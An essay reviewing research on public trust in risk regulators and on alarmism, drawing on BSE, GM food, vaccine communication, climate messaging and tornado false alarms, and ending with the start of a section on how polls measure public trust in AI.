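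*Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies that tested whether people believe bad news more readily than good news. People had more confidence in research that indicated a health risk than in research that indicated little risk, and the credibility of the source did not change this. They also had more confidence in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in those that found it harmless. People are therefore likely to have less confidence in a regulator's good news about a chemical than in its bad news, even if they think well of the regulator.

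Some of the asymmetry may simply be good reasoning. Suppose a well-run plant has an accident on 1 day in 1,000 and a badly run plant on 1 day in 100. An accident should then multiply a resident's odds that her local plant is badly run by 10. A quiet day should lower those odds, but only by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, because badly run plants have quiet days nearly as often as well-run ones. The number of quiet days needed to cancel one accident is:

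```
n = log 10 ÷ log (0.999 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 254
```

A plant's policies can be better evidence of how well it is run than a day without an incident. If 80% of well-run plants allow surprise inspections and only 20% of badly run ones do, learning that a plant allows them should multiply the odds that it is well run by four. Learning that it refuses should divide those odds by four, so good and bad news count equally in this case.

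In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) reanalysed Slovic's data and found that the asymmetry was weaker for items about policies than for items about particular events. In a new study it was weaker again for the pharmaceutical industry, chosen as a less risky hazard than nuclear power, and there good policies affected trust more than bad ones did. If they are right, a regulator gains little trust by announcing another month without an accident, but may gain a good deal by adopting a rule that a careless regulator would avoid.

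All these studies asked people to predict their reactions to imaginary news or to rate it on paper. People may be poor judges of how they would feel after a real accident, or a year later.

### What people already believe

Prior attitudes could produce the same asymmetry even if people gave bad news no special weight. In the following example, people discount news that conflicts with their view of a technology. The figures show how far each kind of news moves their trust in the technology's regulator on a ten-point scale.

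| | Share of the public | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 60% | −3 | +1 |
| Undecided | 20% | −2 | +2 |
| Supporters | 20% | −1 | +3 |
| Average | | −2.4 | +1.6 |

On average, bad news appears 50% more powerful than good news, but only because most of this public opposes the technology. If the same proportion supported it instead, good news would appear 50% more powerful than bad news.

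Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, could use GM food to compare the two explanations because British opinion leaned towards opposing it. Their 396 respondents showed the usual asymmetry overall, although those with clear views on GM food judged events in line with those views, as in the example. Bad news still had more effect than good among people with intermediate attitudes, so the asymmetry principle held for the people a regulator has the best chance of persuading.

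Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, asked people about the nuclear industry in one study and the food supply industry in another. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news, though this alone proves little because they trusted it less to begin with. In the nuclear study, they also rated good news as less positive than trusting people did, and considered bad news more informative than good. An organization that has lost people's trust therefore has to regain it from people who give its good news less credit.

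Real news does not always have the predicted effect. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) describe a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh that tracked opinion over time and found that media reports on the risks of GM food did not affect trust in regulators. In other studies they cite, hearing about the risks of nanotechnology lowered trust in industry leaders. One possible reason for the difference is that British readers already had an opinion of their food regulators before the GM reports, largely because of the BSE crisis in beef.

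### Mad cow disease

*Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) describes how the British government handled bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which appeared in the country's cattle in November 1986. By 1988 a thousand cattle had the disease. The government banned the feed suspected of spreading it and ordered the slaughter of suspect animals, but paid farmers only half of each animal's value. Critics pointed out that this gave farmers a reason to hide sick cattle, which might then end up as food.

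Throughout this period the government maintained that people could not catch the disease from meat. In 1990 a cat died of a similar illness, which suggested that BSE could pass between species, and beef sales fell. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and sales recovered. In 1995 a television documentary reported that a nineteen-year-old had died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease that rarely affects young people. The government held no inquiry and repeated that there was no evidence BSE could cause CJD, although by then it was clear that some carcasses were leaving slaughterhouses with the banned offal still in them.

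On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that scientists had found a new variant of CJD in ten young people and could not rule out a link with beef. Consumption of British beef fell by 40%.

"No evidence" should reassure people only if the evidence would probably have turned up by then. Suppose any human disease caused by infected beef would take ten years to appear. Four years after the first sick cow, there would be no human cases whether beef was deadly or harmless, so their absence should not change anyone's belief about the risk. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing based on British social research, warns politicians not to present a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

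A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers believed the danger to people was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and said the public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people.

People connected GM food with BSE, although BSE has nothing to do with genetic modification. The ESRC programme reports that participants in Lancaster University discussion groups on GM food repeatedly brought up BSE. They responded with scepticism and even derision to official statements that there was no scientific evidence of harm. Ministers sometimes called such reactions hysterical, but BSE had shown people how the authorities behaved when they did not know whether a food was safe, and the authorities faced the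 same uncertainty with GM food.

Retailers did not help maintain public trust. In 1996 Tesco declined to put "may contain" labels on products with GM ingredients, saying they would reduce customers' choice. Soon afterwards the food industry announced that it would label such products to help customers choose.

### The new agency and the recovery of trust

Until 2000 the agriculture ministry both promoted British farming and led on food safety, so its reassurances about beef came from a body with an interest in selling it. The government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency (FSA), which began work in April 2000 and held its board meetings in public. In the Ipsos survey of 2003, 84% agreed that the FSA should take part in decisions about GM food, compared with 79% for the environment and food department, the old ministry's successor, and 62% for the national government. The small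 gap between the FSA and the department makes this weak evidence of the new agency's success. The question was also about who should have a say, rather than whom people trust.

Trust in those responsible for biotechnology fell in Britain in the late 1990s and then recovered. James and Marks used European surveys to calculate the share of British respondents who had confidence in the government, the industry and universities on this subject. It was 40% in 1996, 34% in 1999 and 50% in 2002. The fall followed a run of alarming stories, including a scientist's televised claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and a laboratory study in which pollen from GM maize harmed monarch butterflies. The rebound is harder to reconcile with the asymmetry principle, because within three years trust had risen by more than it had fallen. It also came despite press reports in 2000 that British farmers had unknowingly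 sown thousands of acres with seed containing an unapproved GM variety.

Confidence rose in all three groups, including the industry and the universities, so the new FSA and its open meetings are unlikely to be the only cause. News coverage of GM crops also peaked in 1999 and then became less negative, field studies did not confirm the harm to butterflies, and no illness from GM food appeared. James and Marks prefer an explanation based on prior attitudes and on knowledge of science, which they think may protect trust against bad news. Three surveys of one country cannot separate these causes. They also cannot show how BSE affected confidence, because the 1996 interviews took place after Dorrell's announcement and the series has no earlier figure.

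### Four things a regulator can be open about

"Openness" covers several practices with different effects. The state agency responsible for the leaking barrels could be open about:

- the evidence, by publishing its borehole logs and well tests
- uncertainty, by saying that the solvent would take between 15 and 60 years to reach the wells, or that it does not know
- the process, by naming who made the decision, who paid for the study and which alternatives they rejected
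- bad news, by admitting that it found the barrels two years ago and told nobody

An agency can do any one of these without doing the others. It might publish every borehole log and still not mention the two years of silence, which is probably what the residents most resent. In Sandman and colleagues' experiments, additional technical detail did not affect perceived risk, but the official's conduct sometimes did.

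Researchers have tested openness about uncertainty more thoroughly. Many officials fear that admitting to a margin of error will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that examined this fear, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others were also told that it was uncertain, through either a numerical range or words such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

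People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that communicators can safely give the public numerical ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results during the pandemic. In an experiment with 10,519 people in several countries, giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Vague verbal statements could damage trust in both.

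These results show only that candour about numbers does little harm to trust. Bearth and Siegrist point out that there is little evidence that it increases trust.

The experimental findings also apply less well to a case like BSE. A statistical office that reports between 1.2 and 1.4 million unemployed knows what it is counting and roughly how far out it might be. In 1990 nobody knew whether BSE could infect people, or how many it would kill if it could. The ESRC programme calls this ignorance, as opposed to risk, because neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities are well defined. Officials who face it cannot honestly give a range, so they have to say in words that they don't know, the form that did worse in the experiments. They might reduce the damage by saying what would settle the question, when an answer is likely and what they are doing in the meantime, but the experiments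 did not test that.

Openness about bad news can raise trust while lowering acceptance. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some read vague reassurance about a vaccine, and others read specific information about its good or bad features. Disclosing the bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it left people with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

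This result is awkward for anyone who treats trust as a means to acceptance, but it is compatible with trust increasing acceptance, because candour also told people something unwelcome about the vaccine. Suppose the unwelcome fact lowers willingness by 6 points, candour raises trust by 4 points, and each point of trust adds a quarter of a point to willingness. Willingness then falls by 5 points overall, even though the increase in trust raises it by 1. The health authority would benefit later, when it recommends something with no new drawback to disclose, if people still remember that it was honest. A single survey experiment cannot show whether they do.

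A minister who needs high vaccination rates by the end of the month may still prefer vague reassurance, but this evidence suggests that he would lose trust without gaining any vaccinations. His choice would be harder if vague reassurance worked in the short run, as it appears to have done with beef in the early 1990s.

### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Public engagement can also mean different things. A regulator can inform people of what it has decided, consult them but keep the decision for itself, or share the decision, which requires it to be bound by their answer. The American planner Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that informing and consulting people without giving them some power is tokenism. She placed both in the middle of her ladder of citizen participation, well below citizen control.

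GM Nation? was a consultation, so the government remained free to decide. In March 2004 it approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions, but the developer, Bayer, then withdrew the maize. The roughly 37,000 responses to the debate came from fewer than one British adult in a thousand. Even if the meetings had changed the mind of everyone who took part, the debate could affect trust across the country only if it also impressed people who just heard about it.

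There is little sign that it did. Ipsos interviewed a representative sample just after the debate ended and could compare the answers with those of 296 people who had answered the same questions a year earlier.

| | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the government adequately regulates GM food | 20% | 19% |
| Not confident | 41% | 55% |
| Want organisations separate from government to regulate it | 59% | 79% |
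| Want organisations separate from industry to regulate it | 65% | 80% |
| Would like to be consulted personally | 27% | 45% |

With samples of this size, a difference of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be chance, so the rise in distrust is probably real. But it would be hasty to blame the debate for it, just as it would be hasty to credit the FSA with the earlier recovery. The interviews took place in the summer of 2003, when the government was accused of exaggerating intelligence about Iraqi weapons, and people who doubted its word on that may also have doubted it on food. The table does rule out a large gain in trust from the consultation, unless something else lowered trust even more.

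Acceptance of GM food did not fall along with confidence in its regulation. The share who found it acceptable rose from 22% to 27% and the share who found it unacceptable rose from 36% to 40%, but both changes were within the margin of error. In a separate series of polls, opposition fell from 56% in February 2003 to 36% that summer, mainly because more people said they neither supported nor opposed it. The question appeared among different topics in those polls, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a government would have been wrong to judge trust in the regulator by opposition to GM food.

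The relationship between scepticism and trust also differs between social groups. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, used the 2002 and 2003 surveys and found that greater scepticism went with less trust among more privileged people, but with more trust among working-class and less educated people. The cause of this difference is not obvious, but the difference is a reason not to generalize from the people who attend a meeting. Taylor-Gooby warns that consultations may direct policy towards the interests of the groups most prominent in them.

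To test properly whether engagement affects people who do not take part, researchers would need to hold consultations in a random selection of towns, then survey people who had not attended, both in those towns and in towns without consultations. None of the studies described here did this. The closest evidence is what people say they would respond to, and their answers favour giving the public power rather than information. Slovic's students were most impressed by a citizens' board that could close the plant. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that four things were particularly important for maintaining trust in the regulation of GM crops: labelling GM products, consulting the public, making biotechnology companies liable for damage, and making a test available to detect GM produce.

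Except for consultation, the items on that list work even for people who trust nobody. A label lets them avoid the product, a test lets a consumer group check the label, and liability gives the company a reason to be careful whatever its values are. These measures resemble the "relational assurances" that Cvetkovich and Winter describe, and an agency that offers them asks people to take less on faith.

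### Well-placed trust

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in the north-west of England. Government scientists gave the farmers a wrong forecast of how long the contamination would last. As Taylor-Gooby recounts from Brian Wynne's research, they also made elementary mistakes in their experiments because they did not understand sheep behaviour or the local land. The errors cost the farmers a great deal of money, and the farmers came to doubt whatever the scientists said. A survey would have recorded this as a fall in trust, but the farmers were right to doubt the forecasts.

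Bearth and Siegrist object to treating every fall in trust as a fault to repair. They call this the trust deficit model, after the older knowledge deficit model, because in both, experts decide in advance what the public should think. In the trust deficit model, that includes which sources the public should trust. They also dispute the common belief that trust is collapsing. In a 2017 European survey, trust in the national government had risen or held steady in most countries. American confidence in scientists was stable. A 2019 American study did find a continuing decline in trust in political institutions, but people overestimated how steep it was.

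They argue that the fear of losing trust can distort decisions, and their example is Germany after Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. American newspapers treated the accident largely as a natural disaster, while German ones discussed energy policy and the alternatives to nuclear power. Many Germans thought that if such an accident could happen in a country as technically advanced as Japan, it could happen in Germany too. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who had strongly advocated nuclear power, now declared that she would not accept its small remaining risk, and Germany sped up the closure of its reactors.

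Bearth and Siegrist think that German politicians changed course partly because they feared losing voters' trust just before elections. Trust in the operators was only one factor. An ethics committee had promised that renewable energy could replace the reactors quickly, cleanly and at modest cost, so nuclear power seemed less necessary as well as more dangerous. In the studies they cite, the fall in acceptance was more closely linked to the fall in perceived benefits than to the rise in perceived risk.

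The case is suggestive, but it depends on a judgement about politicians' motives that opinion surveys cannot confirm. Merkel may have changed her mind about the danger, as she said, and closing the reactors was arguably democratic if voters no longer wanted them. The objection is stronger against the promise that the reactors would be easy to replace. Politicians who reassure the public about an alternative in order to keep its trust repeat the ministry's mistake with beef.

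Since 2023 Japan has been releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific. Eoh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Role of government and information trust in public perception of environmental risk*, surveyed South Koreans about the release and found that people with more trust in government saw less risk in it. Their answers about both trust and risk may reflect an attitude they already held. Either way, whether they are right to be calm depends on how safe the water is and how well someone is monitoring it.

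In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, published as *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which is an attitude of the public, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the institution. In her view, people should trust institutions that are competent, honest and reliable, and distrust the rest. She doubts that transparency alone helps them tell the difference. A large volume of documents can confuse people as easily as inform them, and officials who know that everything will become public may write less candidly. People need information that they, or someone acting for them, can check.

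Bearth and Siegrist also suggest teaching scepticism as a skill. In one study they cite, people were less likely to trust and share false news after reading a few simple guidelines, such as checking whether they recognized the organization behind a story. That check is of limited use with regulators such as the agriculture ministry, which everybody recognized. A shopper in 1990 would have needed to ask what the ministry had tested, how long BSE might take to cause symptoms in people, and who outside the ministry had seen the results. Many shoppers instead went back to buying beef, and any survey of public confidence would have suggested that the ministry's reassurance had worked.

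## Alarmism and its cost to credibility

British ministers kept reassuring the public about beef partly because they feared an alarmist overreaction. If they had warned people off beef in 1990 and BSE had turned out to be harmless to humans, farmers would have lost income needlessly, and newspapers would probably have accused the ministers of scaremongering. The accusation would have been unfair, because a warning that admitted how little anyone knew would have matched the evidence.

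Alarmism is giving a warning stronger than the evidence supports. The speaker usually exaggerates how likely or severe the harm is, but may also give an unsupported date for it. Perceived alarmism is an audience's judgement that a warning exceeds the evidence, whether or not it does. People easily confuse alarmism with fear appeals, which try to persuade people by showing them the harm of doing nothing, and with false alarms, which are warnings of events that do not happen.

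Suppose tests at the leaking site support a 10% chance that solvent will reach the wells this year.

| Warning to residents | Stronger than the evidence? | False alarm if the wells stay clean? |
|---|---|---|
| The solvent will reach your wells this year | Yes | Yes |
| There is a one in ten chance, so drink bottled water | No | Yes, as most people use the term |
| The same one in ten chance, beside a photograph of a sick child | Not in what it claims, though the picture may make 10% feel like more | Yes, as most people use the term |

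A campaigner who says that a solvent will certainly reach the wells is being alarmist even if it does, because she had no grounds for certainty. An official who correctly puts the chance at one in ten is not being alarmist, but nine times out of ten the wells will stay clean, and some residents will remember him as an alarmist.

The stakes determine whether a 10% chance of harm justifies a warning. If a year's bottled water costs a household $300 and drinking contaminated water would cost it $20,000 in illness, bottled water is worth buying whenever the chance of contamination is above 1.5%. Officials would be right to issue warnings just above that threshold, even though about 98 of every 100 would be false alarms.

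### Ten warnings at 10%

Imagine a health agency that warns about ten unrelated hazards over several years, giving each a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its figures are all correct. The chance that none of the ten causes a disaster is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
```

An agency that judged every hazard perfectly would therefore have about a 35% chance of seeing no disasters after ten warnings, and a 39% chance of seeing exactly one.

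The public can learn something about an agency from ten warnings that come to nothing. If an alarmist agency gives a 10% chance each time when the true figure is 1%, all ten warnings will come to nothing about 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the agency equally likely to be accurate or alarmist should now be about 72% sure that it is alarmist. She would have to see 31 warnings in a row come to nothing to be 95% sure. Few people hear that many comparable warnings from one source, and even fewer keep count of them.

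The calculation applies only to independent hazards. If the agency instead warns ten towns on the same river about one flood that has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that none of them will flood. A critic who then counts ten failed warnings is counting the same outcome ten times.

### Disasters that people prevent

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm. This is often called the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that phrase for measures that do a population a lot of good but offer little to any one person in it.

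In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing software, and the new year brought only minor failures. Many people concluded that the Y2K warnings had been a hoax. But the repairs made serious trouble unlikely even if the warnings were right. Suppose someone had given the warnings a 50% chance of being right, and the repairs a 95% chance of preventing serious trouble if the warnings were right. Seeing only minor failures should have lowered her belief in the warnings only to 49%.

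Anyone who predicts a disaster that does not happen can claim that the warning prevented it. Judging such a claim takes evidence other than the outcome. For Y2K, that evidence includes the faults that programmers found while making repairs and what happened where people did less. Critics of the Y2K effort point out that some countries spent much less and also had few failures. Its defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. Both arguments are plausible, so the dispute has never quite ended.

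The ozone layer is a clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British researchers reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985, in 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. Anyone who wonders what happened to the ozone scare can look up measurements of the damage from before and after the treaty. If governments had acted in 1974, there might have been no hole to measure, and the chemists would have found it harder to show they were right.

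### Fear and a feasible response

A fear appeal can be accurate, as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet usually is. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Opponents argue that frightened people become defensive and that fear appeals work only in rare cases.

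*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of studies that compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder one or none. It covered 127 articles and more than 27,000 people, in experiments from 1962 to 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message would respond more favourably than the average person in the comparison group. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". Only 9% of the papers were unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat lower if researchers tended not to publish failures.

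The appeals worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. The extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992, offers an explanation. People who hear a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is to them. If it seems serious, they consider whether they can do anything about it. A resident who learns that her water may be contaminated, and that the town is handing out bottled water, can deal with the danger by collecting some. If she learns only that she may have been drinking solvent for years, she can deal only with her fear, perhaps by deciding that the official who warned her is exaggerating. An accurate warning could gain a reputation for alarmism this way.

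The meta-analysis supports the idea that a feasible response helps, but not the prediction that fear backfires without one. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of psychological research on vaccination, accepts that fear appeals work on average but warns that they may backfire among people who feel unable to follow the advice. Both could be true if such people are a minority in most experiments, because the average would mostly reflect everyone else's response.

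There is less evidence on how fear appeals affect behaviour than on how they affect stated attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. In an experiment reported in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article did not strengthen people's intentions to follow the rules. But the article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment was a poor test of how substantial fear would affect intentions.

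### Climate messages without hope

Nothing one person can do about climate change is as effective as drinking bottled water when the tap water is contaminated, because one person's emissions make almost no difference. So if the extended parallel process model is right, frightening messages about the climate should be especially likely to provoke denial.

The best-known evidence that alarming messages can backfire comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes their two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley students rated their belief in a just world, for example by saying how far they agreed that people get what they deserve. They then read one of two articles about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other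 with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a catastrophe that harms innocent people threatens this belief, and that some people protect it by doubting the catastrophe.

In the other experiment, 45 volunteers watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. Half had first unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to bring the idea of a just world to mind. These volunteers became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

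The samples were very small. With 97 people in two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, about twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people in total (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). The students' two articles also differed in both how gloomy they were and whether they offered solutions, so the result might mean that people need to hear about solutions, not that frightening facts put them off.

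Evidence that frightening climate messages work is fragile. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message increased both perceived risk and willingness to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues) repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample but did not reproduce the main effects.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a much larger test with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants received one of 11 interventions or, in the control group, a passage from a literary text. One intervention was a gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions. Its effects depended on what the researchers measured:

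| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall on average, and a gain of at most 2.3 points out of 100, the most that any intervention achieved |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Willingness to share information on social media | 12.1% higher, the largest gain of any intervention |
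| Trees planted through an effortful task | Apparently fewer |

In the tree-planting task, participants could search pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree. They could also share a fact about how much emissions would fall if people ate less meat and dairy. Gloomy messages therefore made people, even those who doubted climate change, more willing to share information about a partial remedy, but no more willing to do tedious work for one.

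Some of the researchers drew a stronger conclusion in the online magazine Resilience. They suggested that doom may lead people to post catastrophic memes while doing nothing, and wrote that this was "pretty much what we found". The tree-planting result does not support a claim that strong. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. One of these interventions was writing a letter to someone in a future generation, which is not a message of doom. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that some interventions still reduced planting after they adjusted for time, but they advise testing other kinds of behaviour before generalizing.

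The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for campaigners, because these are the people they most need to persuade. Doubters may have found the message alarmist. But the study measured opinions about the climate, not about the message's author, so doubters could have rejected the policies for other reasons.

### False alarms in the laboratory and in tornado country

The false-alarm effect is people's weaker response to warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelling the threat. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, he reported that people reacted with less fear when the threat returned. Fear is only part of how people respond to a warning, though, and his volunteers could do little except wait.

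LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of nights. For each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt. They received a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm.

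Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Very low rates may have done so because a system that almost never gives a false alarm has to issue no warning on many nights when ice is fairly likely. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decision quality. Participants who knew there had been a 30% chance of ice presumably had less reason to feel misled when the roads stayed dry.

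About three-quarters of the tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. After adjustment for tornado strength and other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

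Issuing fewer warnings would reduce false alarms, but forecasters would also miss more tornadoes and give people less notice of others. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties by about the same amount, so trading one for the other would not save lives.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. Respondents put that rate at 39% on average, when it was actually about 87%, and their estimates were unrelated to the real figures for their counties. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings both take shelter more often and notice more of the false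 ones.

When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would be more likely to look for more information before acting, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess the next warning. After a false alarm, people said they mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than they had been during the warning.

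These answers depend on people's memories and predictions, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. Another survey, by Trainor and colleagues and cited by Lim and colleagues, partly reconciles these findings. It also found that people's estimates of the false alarm rate did not match their county's actual rate, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. False alarms may have made them more hesitant even though they did not keep count.

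Hesitation could endanger even people who still take warnings seriously, because checking takes time. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation in Washington State, where an evacuation alarm has repeatedly sounded for no reason. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds nobody else there. One resident says she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, although she knows waiting is probably the wrong decision.

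Individual disasters provide limited evidence that false alarms cause deaths. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster named Spann says he has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, but this rate was barely above the national average, so it can't by itself explain an exceptional number of deaths.

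Tornado warnings also differ from most warnings about new hazards. One agency issues them, and everyone knows within an hour or so whether a tornado came. It may take decades to learn whether a warning about a chemical or a new technology was right, and people may remember only that it came from "experts".

### Who pays for a failed prediction

An alarmist whose prediction fails mostly damages their own credibility if people blame only the speaker, but careful speakers can lose credibility too if people blame everyone who seems to be on the same side.

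Suppose residents hear separate warnings from two environmental groups. They think such groups are equally likely to be reliable or to exaggerate, and they expect 60% of warnings to prove right if the groups are reliable but only 10% if they exaggerate. Residents should therefore give each warning a 35% chance of being right. If the first group's warning then fails, the chance that such groups are reliable drops to 31%, because failure is more likely if they exaggerate. The chance that the second group's warning is right drops to 25%, so that group has lost more than a quarter of its credibility without making a mistake. If residents had judged the two groups separately, they would still give the second group's warning a 35% chance.

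There is little direct evidence that one source's false alarms damage trust in other sources, because studies of false alarms usually examine repeated warnings from the same source. But people do carry suspicion from one case to another, as they did from BSE to GM food. The failure over BSE was a false reassurance, but a false alarm could plausibly have the same effect.

An alarmist's failed prediction does not always damage the credibility of others who warn about the same hazard. A more moderate speaker may seem reasonable by comparison, especially if she disagreed with the prediction before it failed. Disagreeing afterwards is less convincing, since anyone can reject a forecast once it is wrong. But criticizing an ally's exaggeration in advance also gives their opponents something to quote, which may be why many scientists stay quiet.

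### Plain warnings and restraint

People who favour stating extreme risks plainly argue that nobody can prepare for a danger that experts have played down. Precautions such as buying bottled water are often cheap compared with the potential loss, so one warning that proves right can justify many false alarms. Research on fear appeals suggests that a frightening message is more likely to help than to backfire, at least when people can do something about the danger. Failing to warn can also damage credibility. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and colleagues in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

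People who favour restraint point out that precautions can be burdensome and that the public has limited time and patience for them. The tornado records suggest that needless warnings may lead to deaths later. A speaker can also justify a warning about almost anything by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but nobody can measure such a small probability for a hazard without precedent, and the true probability might be a thousand times smaller. Researchers who warn that AI could cause human extinction face the same choice, and some of their critics already call them "doomers".

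Speakers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating how bad the harm would be from how likely it is. An official can say plainly that a dam failure would drown the town and that the chance of one this year is about 1 in 500. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that including the probability would make people more willing to follow his advice, and van der Bles and colleagues' experiments on uncertainty suggest that giving a range would reduce trust in him only slightly. When nobody knows the probability, as with BSE in 1990, he has to say so.

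He cannot fully control what people hear. A newspaper may put the flooded town in its headline and the 1 in 500 probability in the ninth paragraph, and if the dam holds, readers may remember him as the man who predicted a flood. Stating the severity and the probability in the same sentence makes it harder to quote one without the other. It also leaves a written record of what he claimed, which he will need if there is no flood in the next ten years.

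## Whom the public trusts on AI

Researchers who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are speaking to people who already have opinions about AI companies, scientists and governments. Pollsters have measured many of these opinions in the United States, and news reports tend to describe them all as trust in AI. But the polls ask four different kinds of question:

- guidance: whose advice about AI safety would you rely on?
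- management: who should make decisions about AI, or write and enforce the rules?
- liking: is your opinion of this person, company or technology favourable?
- the product: do you trust what an AI system tells you?

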